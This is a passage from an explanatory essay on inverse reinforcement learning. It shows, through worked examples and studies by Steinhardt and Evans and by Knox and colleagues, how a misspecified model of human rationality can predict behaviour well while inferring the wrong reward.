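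Skalse and Abate left open whether their discounting result has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounting. The paper cited earlier on agents with non-exponential discounting concludes that their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward to identify the optimal policy. It can also be hard to detect that a model assumes the wrong form of discounting. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and the prize is worth 2 to them. Its value is 2/2 = 1 when it is one step away and 2/4 = 0.5 when it is three steps away. An exponential model reproduces both values exactly with γ ≈ 0.71 and an inferred prize value of b ≈ 1.41, so the robot would wrongly prefer the prize worth 1.5. A test with a ten-step delay would need about 1,500 choices to expose the error, because the person would choose the prize 31% of the time and the exponential model would predict 28%. A test without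 any delay would need only about 80.

### How the wrong explanation can predict better

In the examples so far, the wrong model could predict behavior as well as the right one. In a 2017 blog post, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans explain how the wrong model can predict better. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model in which the person is working toward the goal could predict all 100, but if it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, it gets only 98 right.

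The same thing can happen with log loss. Suppose the enjoyment model gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day. Its average log loss is 0.056, mostly because of day 100. If the goal model gives the correct action a probability of 94% every day, its average log loss is 0.062. A researcher who compared these scores would choose the enjoyment model, even though the reward it infers is the opposite of what the person wants. A robot that used it might try to find the person more of the same boring work.

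A person's long-term goal may affect only a few of their recorded actions, so a model that gets the goal wrong could still predict most of those actions well. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that someone who works towards a goal behaves differently in small ways from someone who enjoys the work, so an accurate model of the goal should predict the details better. But they point to a counterexample from language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees. The tree structure mattered only in uncommon sentences, so it contributed little to the average score.

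Short records make the problem worse. Websites often have only a few minutes of behaviour from each of many users, and perhaps none of those records includes day 100. Even a company that follows the same users for years mostly sees what they do online. It may record a student reading course notes every evening but miss the exam and the job that followed.

Steinhardt and Evans also give an example in which the program's confidence rises and then collapses. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it costs her 1, finishing it gives her a reward of R, and each day of delay costs her very slightly more. A rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, but Alice writes it on the last. They applied two versions of Bayesian IRL to her choices:

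- The version that assumed rational choice with an unknown amount of noise was very confident after six days that R was less than 1, so that the paper wasn't worth writing. When Alice finished it, the estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because the program now explained all nine days as random behaviour.
- The version that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that Alice didn't care about the paper.

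The prediction "Alice won't write today" was correct on each of the first eight days. Because its noise level was adjustable, the rational model could also account for the ninth day, but the resulting fit gave almost no information about what Alice wanted.

### A test with people who had learned the reward

All these examples are hypothetical. In the closest direct test with people, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught participants a reward and then tried to infer it from their choices. Participants chose between recorded clips instead of giving demonstrations, so the study tested models of how people judge behaviour, not how they act.

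Participants recruited online learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. They earned $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed the cost of a move by $1. After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

Two models could explain their answers. Under the partial-return model, which most earlier work used, people compare the total rewards G₁ and G₂ that the van collects within the clips:

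P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

Under the regret model, people compare how much worse each clip is than the best possible driving. When moves have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (G + V*(end))

Here V* is the total reward the best driver could still collect from a given position. The probability of preferring clip 1 has the same form as before, with regret₂ − regret₁ in place of G₁ − G₂.

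Suppose each move has a reward of −1, nothing else affects the reward, and the van is five moves from its destination, so that V*(start) is −5. Two moves towards the destination and two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the moves towards the destination.

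After excluding participants who misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Using the true reward, they measured how well each model predicted answers they had not used to fit its scale. The log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person actually gave, and the partial-return model about 54%.

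The researchers then hid the reward, inferred it from the answers under each model, and calculated how well a van driving optimally for the inferred reward would do under the true one. When they divided the answers into 10 or fewer groups, with at least 181 answers in each, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, though the regret model did better in all but three of the groups. With groups of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05) for every division with at least five groups, except the division into 100 groups.

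In this study, the regret model predicted people slightly better than the partial-return model (a log loss of 0.57 versus 0.62) and inferred a much better reward. The full dataset included 375 answers that Knox and colleagues had collected only to help the partial-return model. Without those answers, the partial-return model's inferred rewards always led to driving worse than random movement, while the regret model's always led to nearly optimal driving. A researcher who compared only the log losses could easily have underestimated how much the choice of model mattered.

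Better prediction may not explain the better rewards. Knox and colleagues also simulated people who followed each model exactly, in 100 random versions of the game, and inferred the reward with the correct model each time. Both models were therefore equally accurate, but the regret model still led to nearly optimal driving more often, regardless of the number of comparisons. Choices based on regret contain more information about the best way to drive.

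A theorem in the paper supports this explanation. Imagine an infinite dataset that contains every pair of clips of some length infinitely often, with answers that follow a given model. The model is identifiable if every reward and discount factor that fit this dataset best have the same optimal policies as the true ones. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The partial-return model can fail in three ways:

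- If people answer without any noise, their answers may not show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble gives an equal chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and the alternative is 0. People prefer a clip of a win to the safe option, and the safe option to a clip of a loss. They would give the same answers if the win were worth 9, but then the gamble would be a bad one.
- If a task can end early, adding a constant to the reward of every move can change the best policy without changing any comparison between clips of equal length. Changing −1 per move to +1, for instance, makes it better never to arrive.
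- If clips are only one move long, the answers reveal nothing about the discount factor, as in the prize example. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use clips of this length.

One limitation of the study is that Knox and colleagues kept only 50 of the 143 participants. They removed 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and 35 for preferring at least one clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining participants were more likely to understand the reward, but the filtering also removed people who make the kinds of mistakes that a human model has to handle in practice. In the first stage of data collection, the researchers chose many pairs of clips because the two models disagreed on them, so the difference in log loss might be smaller for ordinary clips. The reward also had only six unknown numbers, and the game had a single map.

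A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people judge clips by regret but the program assumes partial return. The program then learns each action's advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best action, and treats it as the reward. In the van example, every move towards the destination would get 0 and every move away would get −2, although the true reward is −1 for both. A van that maximised these numbers would drive perfectly to the original destination, but if the destination moved to the other side of the map, it would still drive to the old one.

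### When predictive accuracy is a good guide

When the rationality model is fixed, an inferred reward that predicts behaviour better is usually more accurate. In the prize example, suppose the researcher knows that γ is 0.5 and β is 1. The average log loss is 0.693 if the program sets b to the correct value of 2, 0.701 for 1.5, 0.724 for 3 and 0.813 for 4. The values that fit better are also closer to the truth. Maximum likelihood relies on this pattern, which holds reliably when the rationality model is right and only one reward can explain the behaviour. Hong and colleagues' bound extends part of this guarantee to models that are slightly wrong.

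Comparing rationality models by their predictions is riskier. In the road games, a new model predicted players much better but hardly changed the inferred reward. Whether better prediction is evidence about the reward depends on which choices the model now predicts better, so the researcher needs data that include situations where competing explanations predict different choices.

Varying the environment helps if the right feature varies. Delaying both options equally could add many new situations to the prize data without revealing γ, whereas a few dozen choices with no delay would be enough if β were known. Data from a single environment can be inadequate even if the model is right. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward will give the correct optimal policies if the transition probabilities or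 the discount factor change.

Tasks with known rewards let the researcher test the rationality model separately. Suppose people choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 one step later. With β = 1, they choose the later reward 59% of the time if γ is 0.9 and 44% if γ is 0.5, so about 65 choices would favour the right γ over the other by 20 to 1. The researcher can then use that γ to infer b. The known rewards also rule out the person with reversed signs, provided that people discount assigned rewards the same way they discount things they want for themselves.

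Restricting the possible rewards can settle a decision even when γ stays uncertain. If the researcher knows that b can't be more than 1.5, the robot can safely choose the other prize. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general version of this argument. Suppose the true reward belongs to some restricted set with probability 1 − δ, the program returns a reward from that set whenever one fits, and the rationality model is robust within the set. Then the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. As in the previous section, it is hard to exclude the misleading rewards without excluding the true one. A wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition has a reward, but few real goals fit that restriction.

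Tests on withheld data are more useful when the new situation would make people with different goals act differently. Withholding ten of the 99 boring days would not show that the enjoyment model is wrong. Offering the person a shortcut to the goal would, because the enjoyment model predicts that they will carry on with the task, while the goal model predicts that they will take the shortcut. For existing data, Steinhardt and Evans similarly suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right.

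Even a good test of transfer can't resolve every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, whose case is harder than that of the smoker in an earlier section who wished to quit. Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or sure that he would relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behavior correctly in a wide range of situations, including ones that nobody has recorded. People who know about addiction may still conclude that he doesn't value smoking, and that a robot shouldn't offer him cigarettes. One proposal is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, on the assumption that these reflect their values better. That seems plausible, but it is another normative assumption that we can't test by measuring predictive accuracy.
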